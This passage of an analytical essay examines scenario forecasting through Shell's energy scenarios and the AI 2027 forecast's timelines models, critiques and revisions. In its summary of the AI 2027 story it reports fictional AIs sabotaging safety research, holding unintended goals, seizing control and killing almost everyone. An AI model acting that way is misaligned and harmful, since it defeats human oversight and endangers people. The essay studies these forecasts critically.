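where d is how much cheaper the first option is and k measures how strongly buyers react to cost. Suppose that k is 0.5 and electric cars are 2 cents per kilometre cheaper than petrol cars. Electric cars then take about 73% of the market. But the cost in the formula includes a "convenience factor" for how much people like or dislike each form of energy. If the story says that drivers find charging a nuisance worth 4 cents per kilometre, the electric share falls to 27%. The model works out the share correctly in both cases, but the number that decides it comes from the story.

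| Inputs that the team chooses | Results that the model calculates |
|---|---|
| Population and economic growth | Energy demand by country and sector |
| Carbon prices and efficiency standards | Prices of fuels and electricity |
| Technology costs | Share of each fuel and energy source |
| Public acceptance of nuclear power or wind farms | CO2 emissions from energy |
| People's preferences among forms of energy | Investment, and use of land and water |

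Shell's guide says its scenario team once used numbers to reflect its stories but now uses the model to test them. If a story leads to extremely high or low energy prices, for example, the team has to ask whether people in that world would really behave as the story describes. The model also showed such strong growth in electricity for a 2013 scenario called Oceans that the writers gave electricity a larger part in the story. Shell acknowledges that the model's structure could drive the story and crowd out politics and behaviour, and says it keeps many inputs independent of one another for that reason.

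Independent inputs are easier to discuss, but users can combine inconsistent ones in the model. Shell leaves it to users to check for this, and cross-impact balance analysis makes that sort of check explicit.

### AI as an input

Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) added AI to the company's stories. In Surge, AI brings a new wave of economic growth. In Archipelagos, countries worry about trade, resources and borders, which slows technological progress. Both are exploratory, while the third scenario, Horizon, is normative and works out what it would take to reach net-zero CO2 emissions by 2050.

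AI's effect on the economy enters the energy model as an assumption about growth, so the model's results are not evidence that AI will produce a boom. In a Shell presentation on these scenarios, Wood (2025) calculates GDP as output per worker multiplied by the number of workers, with AI raising the first and reducing the second. If AI made each worker 20% more productive and displaced 5% of workers, GDP would be 14% higher (1.20 × 0.95). If it made them 10% more productive and displaced 10%, GDP would be 1% lower. The energy model then calculates how much energy an economy of that size needs.

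Shell revised the scenarios in January 2026. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) attributes the new version of Archipelagos to continuing economic difficulties, unresolved conflicts and geopolitical tension, and gives both the old and new temperatures. The GDP figures below come from Sustainability Magazine's *Shell's Energy Security Scenarios* (2026).

| | Archipelagos | Surge | Horizon |
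|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP in 2060 (2026 edition) | $315 trillion | $400 trillion | Lower than in Surge |
| Net-zero CO2 emissions | About 2120 (2025 edition) | 2080 | 2050 |
| Warming in 2100, 2025 edition | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |
| Warming in 2100, 2026 edition | 2.5°C | 2.0°C, after a peak of 2.1°C | 1.5°C |

The economy in Surge is about 27% larger than in Archipelagos in 2060, and its data centres use 5,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2050, yet the world warms by half a degree less. The reason comes from the story, in which factories mass-produce machines that take CO2 out of the air, so the machines quickly become cheaper, and companies willingly pay for the service (Shell, 2025). Without these assumptions, faster growth could easily have meant more warming.

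A reader can't tell how much of the half degree comes from these machines, because the scenarios differ in growth, trade, policy and technology all at once. Shell's guide says the company prefers structurally different futures to simple sensitivity tests. Such futures are good for stretching managers' thinking, but they make the difference between two scenarios hard to explain. A run of Surge with expensive carbon removal and everything else unchanged would show how much the machines contribute.

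### MIT's check of the Sky scenario

Sky is a 2018 Shell scenario in which the world's energy system reaches net-zero CO2 emissions by 2070. Shell's energy model calculates emissions but not temperatures, so Shell turned to MIT's Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change for the temperature results. *Meeting the Goals of the Paris Agreement* (Paltsev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2018) describes them.

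Shell supplied the data behind Sky, including CO2 emissions from energy. The MIT researchers estimated emissions of other gases separately, with contributions from Shell's experts. They used their own economic model and American and international agencies' estimates of the cost of cutting methane and other gases. For CO2 from land, they assumed that deforestation would slow and reforestation increase until net emissions reached zero in 2070.

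They fed all this into MIT's Integrated Global System Modeling framework and ran its climate component 400 times with the same emissions. Across the runs they varied how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, how much airborne particles affect temperature, and how fast the oceans absorb heat and carbon.

| Result for Sky | Value |
|---|---|
| Median warming by 2100 | 1.75°C |
| Range covering 90% of runs | 1.39 to 2.15°C |
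| Chance of staying below 2°C | 85% |
| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | 13% |

With a large additional effort to restore forests, median warming came close to 1.5°C. Shell's two scenarios from 2013 had median warming of 2.4 and 2.7°C, and chances of 7% and 1.5%, respectively, of staying below 2°C.

Like the IPCC's warming probabilities, the 85% applies only if the world follows Sky's emissions path. That path requires emissions from energy to fall by 0.9 billion tonnes a year between 2035 and 2070, faster than they rose between 2000 and 2015. Shell's *Meeting the goals of the Paris Agreement* (2018) acknowledges that Sky leaves no room for delayed deployment, indecisive policy or countries going back on their commitments.

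The check was also not fully independent. Haigh, who led development of Shell's energy model, is one of the paper's four authors, and Shell gave the program $100,000 towards the cost. The paper discloses both facts and states that MIT is responsible for the analysis and conclusions. Shell had the least opportunity to influence the climate modelling, and other researchers can repeat that part with a different climate model because the emissions are published.

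Shell and MIT repeated the exercise for later scenarios. Paltsev, Sokolov and colleagues (2021), in *Changing the Global Energy System*, found median warming of 2.52, 2.28 and 1.47°C for three of them. For each scenario they also gave a "likely" range, such as 2.40 to 2.64°C, which covers only the middle third of the results. Someone who compared these ranges with Sky's 90% range would wrongly conclude that the climate had become much easier to predict.

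### What the cautionary statement covers

Shell's 2026 scenarios come with a warning that they are not projections, forecasts, strategy or a business plan, that they may include events that are "only remotely possible", and that investors should not rely on them. Shell says it assumes no particular outcome for Surge and Archipelagos, and uses plausible assumptions to work out what could happen. Horizon assumes that its goal is met, and its details are technically possible but not necessarily plausible.

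The sorting is the most informative part, because readers can see from it that they shouldn't treat Horizon's 2050 date as something Shell expects. The statement also describes a three-year operating plan and a ten-year outlook, which are separate from the stories and have a different use. Shell updates them every year to reflect what it can reasonably expect to see.

But the statement doesn't indicate how likely Surge or Archipelagos is, so readers can't tell whether either is among the remotely possible events. According to the statement, the scenarios are not projections, yet the same page refers to "projected global warming" of 2.5°C, which is a projection by the IPCC's definition. Readers also can't tell from the statement which numbers the team chose and which the model calculated.

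Shell also makes claims that the warning seems to rule out. In its key messages for 2025, it calls it likely that oil demand will grow by 3 to 5 million barrels a day into the early 2030s, that energy emissions will peak within a decade, and that the world will eventually reach net zero. Shell also inferred from Surge and Archipelagos, in a blog post that February, that warming was unlikely to exceed 2 to 2.5°C. Two stories chosen for contrast can't support that "unlikely", for the same reason that the IPCC's database can't supply odds. Eleven months later, warming in the revised Archipelagos was at the top of that range. MIT's *Post-COP30, more aggressive policies needed to cap global warming at 1.5 C* gives a median of 2.74°C by 2100 if current trends continue.

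### Whose future is it?

Critics of corporate scenarios object that a firm can present the future it prefers as a neutral possibility, and a company that sells oil and gas has an interest in which futures look normal. In *Strategy disclosure for declining oil and gas demand*, published by the investor network PRI, shareholders argue that Shell has built its strategy on growing demand for oil and gas while many analysts expect a decline. They cite Shell's scenarios and its plan to increase production by 1% a year until 2030.

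Shell's standard response, given in its cautionary statement, is that its exploratory scenarios assume no outcome and are one of many considerations in its strategy. But Shell also reports that its leaders have used scenarios to help make decisions for more than 50 years, so scenarios and strategy can't be completely separate. The response also doesn't address the choice of inputs. With 75 inputs, modellers could favour an outcome without assuming it, by making small, defensible choices that lean the same way.

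The evidence on oil demand is weaker than the shareholders suggest. They cite the research firm Rystad, which expects oil to peak in the early 2030s, but Shell's 2025 key message also has demand growing until about then and slowly declining afterwards. The assumption that carbon removal will be cheap deserves more suspicion. According to Wood (2026), in a Shell presentation on the new edition, the world in Surge still extracts carbon equivalent to 21.7 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2060, twenty years before it reaches net zero. Cheap removal makes this possible, which suits an oil company well. The assumption may be right, but outsiders should ask Shell to vary it first.

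## AI 2027: a story set earlier than its authors' median dates

Shell warns readers not to take its scenarios as forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), by contrast, called their story, *AI 2027*, a "best guess" and wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy. The research they published alongside it mostly gives later dates for the story's central event.

### What came out on 3 April 2025

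The story starts in mid-2025, moves several months at a time, and then goes month by month through 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AIs make its software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder. The AIs then speed up the research that improves them, and within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task.

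There are signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues, the AIs gradually take control of government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, and the United States makes a deal with China.

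The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added the hopeful ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. They also tried writing a version in which a much longer pause solved the problem, but couldn't make the politics believable. The hopeful ending therefore depends on luck, because the company has only a few months' lead in which to get its safety work right.

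Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time, and Romeo Dean, a student, worked on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from over 100 people.

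Five supplements came with the story, and the AI Futures Project's *Research* page matches each to a claim in the plot. The last column of the table comes from Lifland's and Kokotajlo's recollections of the drafting.

| Supplement | Claim in the story | Part it played in the drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | By 2027, AIs trained with 1,000 times GPT-4's computing power, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants | The figures went straight into the story |
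| Timelines | Superhuman coding in 2027 | Mostly explained a date the team had already chosen |
| Takeoff | Superintelligence in 2028 | Helped to space out the milestones, then served as a check |
| AI goals | AIs don't share the goals their developers intended | Supplied the list from which the team picked the likeliest goals |
| Security | Spies steal the leading AI | Confirmed that theft was likely and informed details of the cyberattacks |

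The page introduces all five supplements as "detailed research supporting these predictions", but its separate descriptions are more careful. It describes the compute supplement as containing the models "behind" its predictions, and the timelines, takeoff and security supplements as explaining why the team finds a claim plausible. This difference in wording matches the drafting history quite well, but only a reader who knew that history would notice.

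### The first model: extending a trend

Both timelines models forecast when the first superhuman coder will arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times faster than the AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. A company with 200 research engineers could therefore run 6,000 copies.

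The time-horizon-extension model starts from a March 2025 study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. The model estimates how many more doublings are needed to reach a superhuman coder and how long they will take.

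| Input (middle value, with 80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Length of the next doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | The same |
| Chance that doublings stay equally long, get shorter, or get longer | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
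| Extra time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | The same |
| Lead of companies' internal AIs over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | The same |

A working year here is 2,000 hours, so ten years is 20,000 hours. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were not always experts and did not know the code beforehand. Jurkovic thought AIs with a much shorter horizon might outperform humans at many coding tasks.

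The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and a faster 3.5 months since 2024, which rests on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic also consider superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, about 4 and about 3.6 months. They argued that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one.

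The middle inputs can be worked through by hand. From 15 minutes to 1.5 months is about 10 doublings, and from 15 minutes to 10 years is about 16.3. After adding four months for speed and cost and subtracting 1.2 for the companies' internal lead, the dates are:

| Growth | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Mid-2031 | Early 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Mid-2028 | Late 2027 |

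All of these dates are later than the story's March 2027. The remaining step brings them forward by assuming that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. In Lifland's version, by the time a superhuman coder arrives, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI. In Jurkovic's, they improve 5.5 times as fast. Half of all progress in the model comes from better algorithms and half from computing power, so Lifland's 8.5 makes overall progress about 4.75 times as fast. With this speedup included, Lifland's simulated median is August 2027.

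### The second model: a test score and seven gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, benchmarks-and-gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of tasks that engineers at AI companies do, such as speeding up the code that trains a model. Lifland and Jurkovic set the target score at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but the forecasters entered their own date estimates in the model. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave August 2025 to November 2026.

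An AI that does well on RE-Bench still can't replace an engineer, so the model adds the time needed to cross seven consecutive gaps. The figures below are middle estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete software projects that take a human about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work on files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
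| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work on AI companies' actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Whatever the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation correlates the gaps, so if one is hard to close, the others tend to be hard too. It then shortens the total time to account for AI's help with research. From about 2028 it slows progress, because companies can't keep increasing their spending and hiring at the same rate. The blogger titotal later reran Lifland's version without the speedup from AI, which delayed the median by four years.

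FutureSearch expected AIs to handle month-long projects sooner than Lifland did, but its overall dates were later because it expected the other gaps to take longer to close, especially working without feedback. Its forecasters pointed out that AIs taking RE-Bench had checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts did. They also doubted that AIs would soon plan as well as people in jobs where nobody scores their work.

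Nobody can measure these gaps yet, because the AIs don't exist. Lifland's range for working without feedback shows how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. He guessed that removing RE-Bench's automatic scoring would set AIs back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is vaguer still, and then by 10 to 50%, because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would already have learned much of what it needed. He had a chatbot combine the three ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that because it seemed "roughly right". The model makes this reasoning visible, so anyone who disagrees can change a number and run it again. But the result is still mostly opinion, with very little measurement behind it.

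### The dates side by side

| Forecast of the first superhuman coder | Date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **The story** | March 2027 | |
| **Time-horizon-extension** (median) | | |
| Lifland | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2033 |
| **Benchmarks-and-gaps** (median) | | |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 |
| Lifland | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
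| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| **All-things-considered** (median) | | |
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The story's date is a few months earlier than the earliest of these medians and about six years earlier than the latest. It is close to the models' most likely years, which for Lifland were 2026 in the first model and 2027 in the second. His first model also gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The story's date is slightly early compared with that model and near the early end of the likely range in FutureSearch's forecasts.

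Like Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch moved to later dates, away from the story's, when they considered factors outside their models. Jurkovic's all-things-considered median is 2028, while both of his models gave 2027. FutureSearch's is a year later than its model's median.

### How the story kept its date

According to the AI Futures Project's published record of its authors' past views, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been 2027 since late 2022. AGI here means AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The team began the first draft in January 2024, when Lifland's median was 2038.

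Kokotajlo's reasons at that point, as Lifland described them to AXRP, were that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train them for those. He thought a few more rounds of scaling up that training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AIs would still have much room to improve after 2027. These reasons did not come from either published model. METR's time-horizon data, on which the first model depends, came out more than a year after drafting began and only weeks before publication.

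The benchmarks-and-gaps work came early enough to change both authors' forecasts, and it moved them in opposite directions. Early versions gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, and he brought his median forward to 2032 in December 2024 and to 2031 by publication. The same argument was the main reason Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, which put it past the date in his own story two months before the story came out. In fifteen months, the difference between their medians shrank from eleven years to three.

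The team considered moving the plot back by a year. Kokotajlo later explained that this would have taken extra work without really changing the story's implications. He said they would have rewritten the story if the models had made 2027 look implausible. The team mentioned his new median in the site's first footnote.

The team also put much less effort into the timelines model than into the story, about 5% as much by Lifland's estimate. They sent the model to everyone who received the later drafts, but he thinks almost none of those people looked at it. FutureSearch's forecasters did, mainly to supply their own numbers. Nobody raised the problems that a stranger found two months after publication, so the comments from over 100 people are evidence of care over the plot but only weak evidence about the model.

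### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the computational physicist who writes as titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", which examined the code as well as the text.

The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025, whatever its starting value, even 15 nanoseconds. titotal also complained that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model.

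In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, the team argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AIs already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the objection about nanosecond starting horizons. It doesn't justify the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the team said it remained highly uncertain about the curve. Lifland had since estimated how hard various doublings would be, without first checking what his estimates implied for the model. They implied that the published curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

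A deeper disagreement is about whether the curve should bend upwards at all. The team argues that it must at some point, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. titotal replied that on the model's middle inputs an AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and that it was unclear what would cause this improvement, since little new data, computing power or research could arrive in that time. Lifland answered that very long tasks mostly call for the same few skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that has nearly mastered them improves at all long tasks at once. METR's data can't settle the question, because both arguments are about AIs far beyond any that existed.

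titotal showed how little the data could settle by drawing six curves that arguably fit METR's eleven data points, though some of them do so only if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring a few of the points. By Lifland's standard of ten years, they put the superhuman coder in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031, 2035 and never. titotal endorsed none of them. The team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. But it is awkward for anyone who treats the model as support for 2027 in particular, since the same evidence is compatible with almost any date.

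Several complaints concerned the gap between what the write-up described and what the code did:

- The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own dates. The team replied that those dates took the curve into account and that it had printed them, but agreed that the text had been unclear.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all. This came from a coding error, which the team corrected.
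- One argument for superexponential growth, in a footnote about companies releasing their models sooner after training, pointed the other way if it pointed anywhere. The team dropped it.

The graph that most people saw was a separate problem, because neither timelines model had produced its curve. It appeared on the story's website and showed the curve rising steeply through past AIs' time horizons. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it when new AIs came out, as mild evidence for their forecast. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the graph left out the two oldest AIs in METR's data. When titotal pressed the point, Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it was not typical of them.

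The team apologised and called the graph a simplified picture of the story's path. It added that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run for March 2027, so a real run would have made the new AIs look like stronger evidence for short timelines. That may well be right, but people who compared new results with the curve had no way to know that they weren't testing the published model.

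### The "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment soon after the critique appeared. They conceded several mistakes and gave titotal $500 under a scheme that pays people who find errors, but they disputed that the model was bad. Lifland called it the "least bad" timelines model available, and argued that publishing a flawed model let others see the reasoning and improve on it. By then he had revised both models, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030. The revised models still gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

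Lifland estimated that someone who was very confident that growth would not be superexponential, apart from AI's help with research, but who accepted the rest of the model, would still put that chance above 10%. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who agreed with much of the critique recalled doing something similar, setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when first trying out the code. The dispute over the curve therefore changes the result by perhaps 15 to 30 percentage points, which is a lot but still leaves 2027 a serious possibility.

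titotal's larger objection was to people making life decisions on the strength of such a model. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs strong theory or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. titotal offered no alternative model and recommended plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty.

The team's best reply was that "extreme uncertainty" can mean different things. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some view of the next ten years, even an unspoken one. They could spread the chance of AGI evenly over the next thousand years or give some weight to AI researchers who expect it soon, and the two views lead to different choices. This is a good argument for putting numbers on one's beliefs but a weaker one for this model, because a student could take the researchers' views seriously without simulating anything.

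### What the supplements were for

The critique set off a second argument, about why the research was there at all. Much of it was in the comments on the blogger Zvi's post *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Zvi welcomed the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title.

Some readers found the presentation misleading. One thought the publicity implied that the forecasts came directly from the research, when the research had only informed them. This reader had never put much weight on the technical analysis and saw the forecast as the intuitions of well-informed people, with curves chosen to fit them. The reader still gave those intuitions some weight, but as a different kind of evidence from simple extrapolations of existing trends. Another reader had found that people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the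 quantitative models had not generated the story.

Defenders said that nobody forecasts anything this complicated from a formal model. One who had followed the drafts closely described the timelines supplement as a sanity check, like a quick calculation in an essay. This defender said that the authors had a much richer picture in their heads and that critics should argue with the story, and wondered whether the team should have left the supplements out.

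Kokotajlo's account falls between the two. The team wrote the story and the supplements in parallel over many months and edited each in light of the other. The date came from his median, which he had formed partly from a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

A sanity check is useful only if it could have failed, and titotal's six curves suggest that a forecaster who wanted 2027 could nearly always find a model to match. But the check did change the views of the people who ran it, and FutureSearch got 2032 from the same structure with different inputs. The timelines supplement therefore supports the conditional claim that 2027 is a reasonable possibility for someone who shares Lifland's or Jurkovic's guesses. It is much less useful to a reader who has no opinion about those guesses and assumes that the data produced them.

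Lifland conceded part of this when readers raised it. He had been frustrated by other people's forecasts that obscured how much they relied on judgement, and he admitted that he might be doing the same. He had not considered a prominent disclaimer before publication. Now he hesitated to add one because he feared that people outside his circle would dismiss the work as useless, though he suspected he was rationalising. He also thought that printing three sets of forecasts prominently at the top of the supplement made the role of judgement fairly clear, which was true only for readers who opened the supplement.

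### Is the likeliest year a fair date for a story?

Some sympathetic readers thought the team should have picked a later year. One asked why the story wasn't set in 2029 or 2030, given that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The reader argued that a later date would still sound alarmingly soon to most people and would keep the story relevant for longer, whereas if 2027 passed quietly, the public would remember only that the forecasters were wrong.

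One defence compared the story to a project plan. Someone may expect a job to take six months but write out only four months of steps, because the other two months are for delays that can't be named in advance. A scenario writer has to name events, so the story naturally follows the four-month version. The critic replied that this makes 2027 the date if everything goes smoothly, which is earlier than expected. That seems right, so Alexander's description of the story as a fast scenario is more informative than "best guess".

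Another defender argued that prudence could favor the early date. If there is a substantial chance of something terrible happening soon, a responsible forecaster might want to warn people about it even if it probably won't happen that early. This is a good reason to set a story in 2027, but it is separate from accuracy. Lifland, however, said that the story's potential to spread had not been an explicit consideration.

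Lifland considered the most likely year a fair choice as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. March 2027 probably meets the first condition on Kokotajlo's view, which the story was meant to represent. It would fail on FutureSearch's all-things-considered forecast, where the 10th percentile is 2027. The second condition is harder to judge, because the team disclosed in a footnote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, while 2027 was in the title.

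## Revising and correcting a published forecast

In the sixteen months after *AI 2027* came out, the team revised its timelines model, disclosed a bug in it and replaced it, but in the story a superhuman coder still arrives in March 2027.

Leaving a published story unchanged saves work and preserves a record of what was predicted. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions make it possible to check years later who was right, and nobody could do that if the text kept changing. But if a team keeps improving its model without updating the story, the story ends up resting on a model the team no longer uses. Readers who follow the link from Kokotajlo and colleagues' story to its timelines research now find, near the top, a pointer to a different model with different dates.

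### Sixteen months of changes

| Date | What the team did | Effect on the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | Published the story and the timelines supplement | Lifland's model medians for the superhuman coder: August 2027 (time-horizon-extension) and December 2028 (benchmarks-and-gaps) |
| 7 April 2025 | Changed the end of Lifland's all-things-considered interval from 2050 to "after 2050" | None on the median |
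| 7 May or 8 June 2025 | Added Lifland's revised versions of both models | Medians move to February 2029 and March 2030 |
| 22 November 2025 | Added a note on modes and medians to the story's front page | None |
| December 2025 | Added a disclaimer, a bug report and smaller corrections to the supplement | Bug worth about nine months |
| 31 December 2025 | Replaced the timelines model with the AI Futures Model | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the April 2025 model |
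| 8 January 2026 | Corrected the comparison of the old and new models | New model's dates "slightly" later |
| 2 April 2026 | Updated the forecasts | Medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier |
| 16 August 2026 | Added two new forecasting methods | Medians somewhat earlier again |

Lifland dated the May revision to 7 May in the supplement, but titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, wrote that the site changed on 8 June. Both dates could be right if Lifland finished the work in May and put it online a month later, but neither account confirms this. titotal had written most of the critique, posted on 19 June, before the new version appeared, and thought the revision met only some of the objections. Lifland apologised for updating the forecast quietly and said the team hoped to announce the change soon.

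### Which change moved the date

Readers who knew about the May revision could follow it easily. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each change to measure how far it moved the median, and linked to the changes in the code. The effects below are in months, and a minus sign means an earlier date.

| Change | Time-horizon-extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 | 8 |
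| Growth becomes more likely to turn superexponential as time horizons lengthen | 5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 | 2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of the number of researchers | 0 | 4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 | 1 |
| Whole revision | 18 | 15 |

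The separate effects add up to 21 and 13 months, not 18 and 15, and Lifland warned that they are accurate only to within a month or two.

Diminishing returns mattered most. The April model implicitly assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the boost lasted. In the revised version, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same amount of progress. Suppose a company has put in 100 units of effort so far and adds 100 a year. If AI raises that to 200 a year, progress is 58% faster than it would have been in the first year but only 26% faster in the second, because the larger total takes longer to double.

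The medians alone overstate how much the revision affected the story. The most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027 in the time-horizon-extension model, and from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The story's date was therefore still defensible as a most likely year, but no longer as a date close to the median.

Lifland made these changes alone and noted that his co-authors did not necessarily endorse them. The supplement has no revised results for Jurkovic or FutureSearch, and everyone's all-things-considered forecasts in it still date from April 2025. The summary table labels each row with its month, so readers can see that it combines old and new versions, but not what the other forecasters would have concluded from the new code.

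### A missing subtraction

In December 2025 the team added a note to the supplement about a bug in how the model handled AI's help with research. The model uses a multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve because of AI, and a multiplier of 1 means no help. In the team's example, it is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The team meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway through the work it should be

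√(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.87

which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code didn't subtract the 1 first, so it calculated

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The multiplier applies only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms, so overall progress at the halfway point should have been about 1.4 times the normal rate instead of about twice. According to the note, the error shifted the median by about nine months.

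The note doesn't specify which version of the model the nine months apply to, and the team did not add a corrected row to the summary table, so readers have to work out the corrected forecasts themselves. If the nine months apply to the April benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's median moves from December 2028 to September 2029.

Another December note, about the time an AI would need to become fast and cheap enough, does not include the correction's effect on the median. Lifland had estimated 6.9 months for this gap. Corrected reasoning would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, which adds roughly 2 to 16 months of work at the 2024 pace. The team also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", six months after Lifland had hesitated to add one.

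### A new model under an old story

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both timelines models. With Lifland's median inputs, it projects a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon-extension model, run the same way, gives January 2027 if growth is superexponential and September 2028 if it is exponential, which is where the "3 to 5 years" comes from. The team divided the five-year difference into its causes:

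- about two years because AI helps less with research before it can fully automate coding
- about one year from new estimates of the inputs, mostly those about time horizons
- about one year because computing power and staff grow more slowly
- about one year because experiments need computing power as well as people

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year change in the forecast date reflects AIs falling short of the growth in time horizons that the old inputs implied. The team said its improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. So someone who followed AI closely through 2025 could not have guessed the new date from events alone.

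The five-year delay is measured from the April 2025 model, not the May revision. It includes the bug fix and the correction for diminishing returns, which Lifland had already partly made in May. Adding the 18 months from May and the nine months from the bug to the five years would give a delay of more than seven years, which nobody on the team estimated.

Newspapers made a different mistake by greatly overstating the delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". Lifland's median had moved from 2030 to about 2032, and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to late 2029. These delays of about two years slightly understate the change, because the new headline milestone, the Automated Coder, is easier to reach than the old one, the superhuman coder.

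### The medians move back

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2030 |

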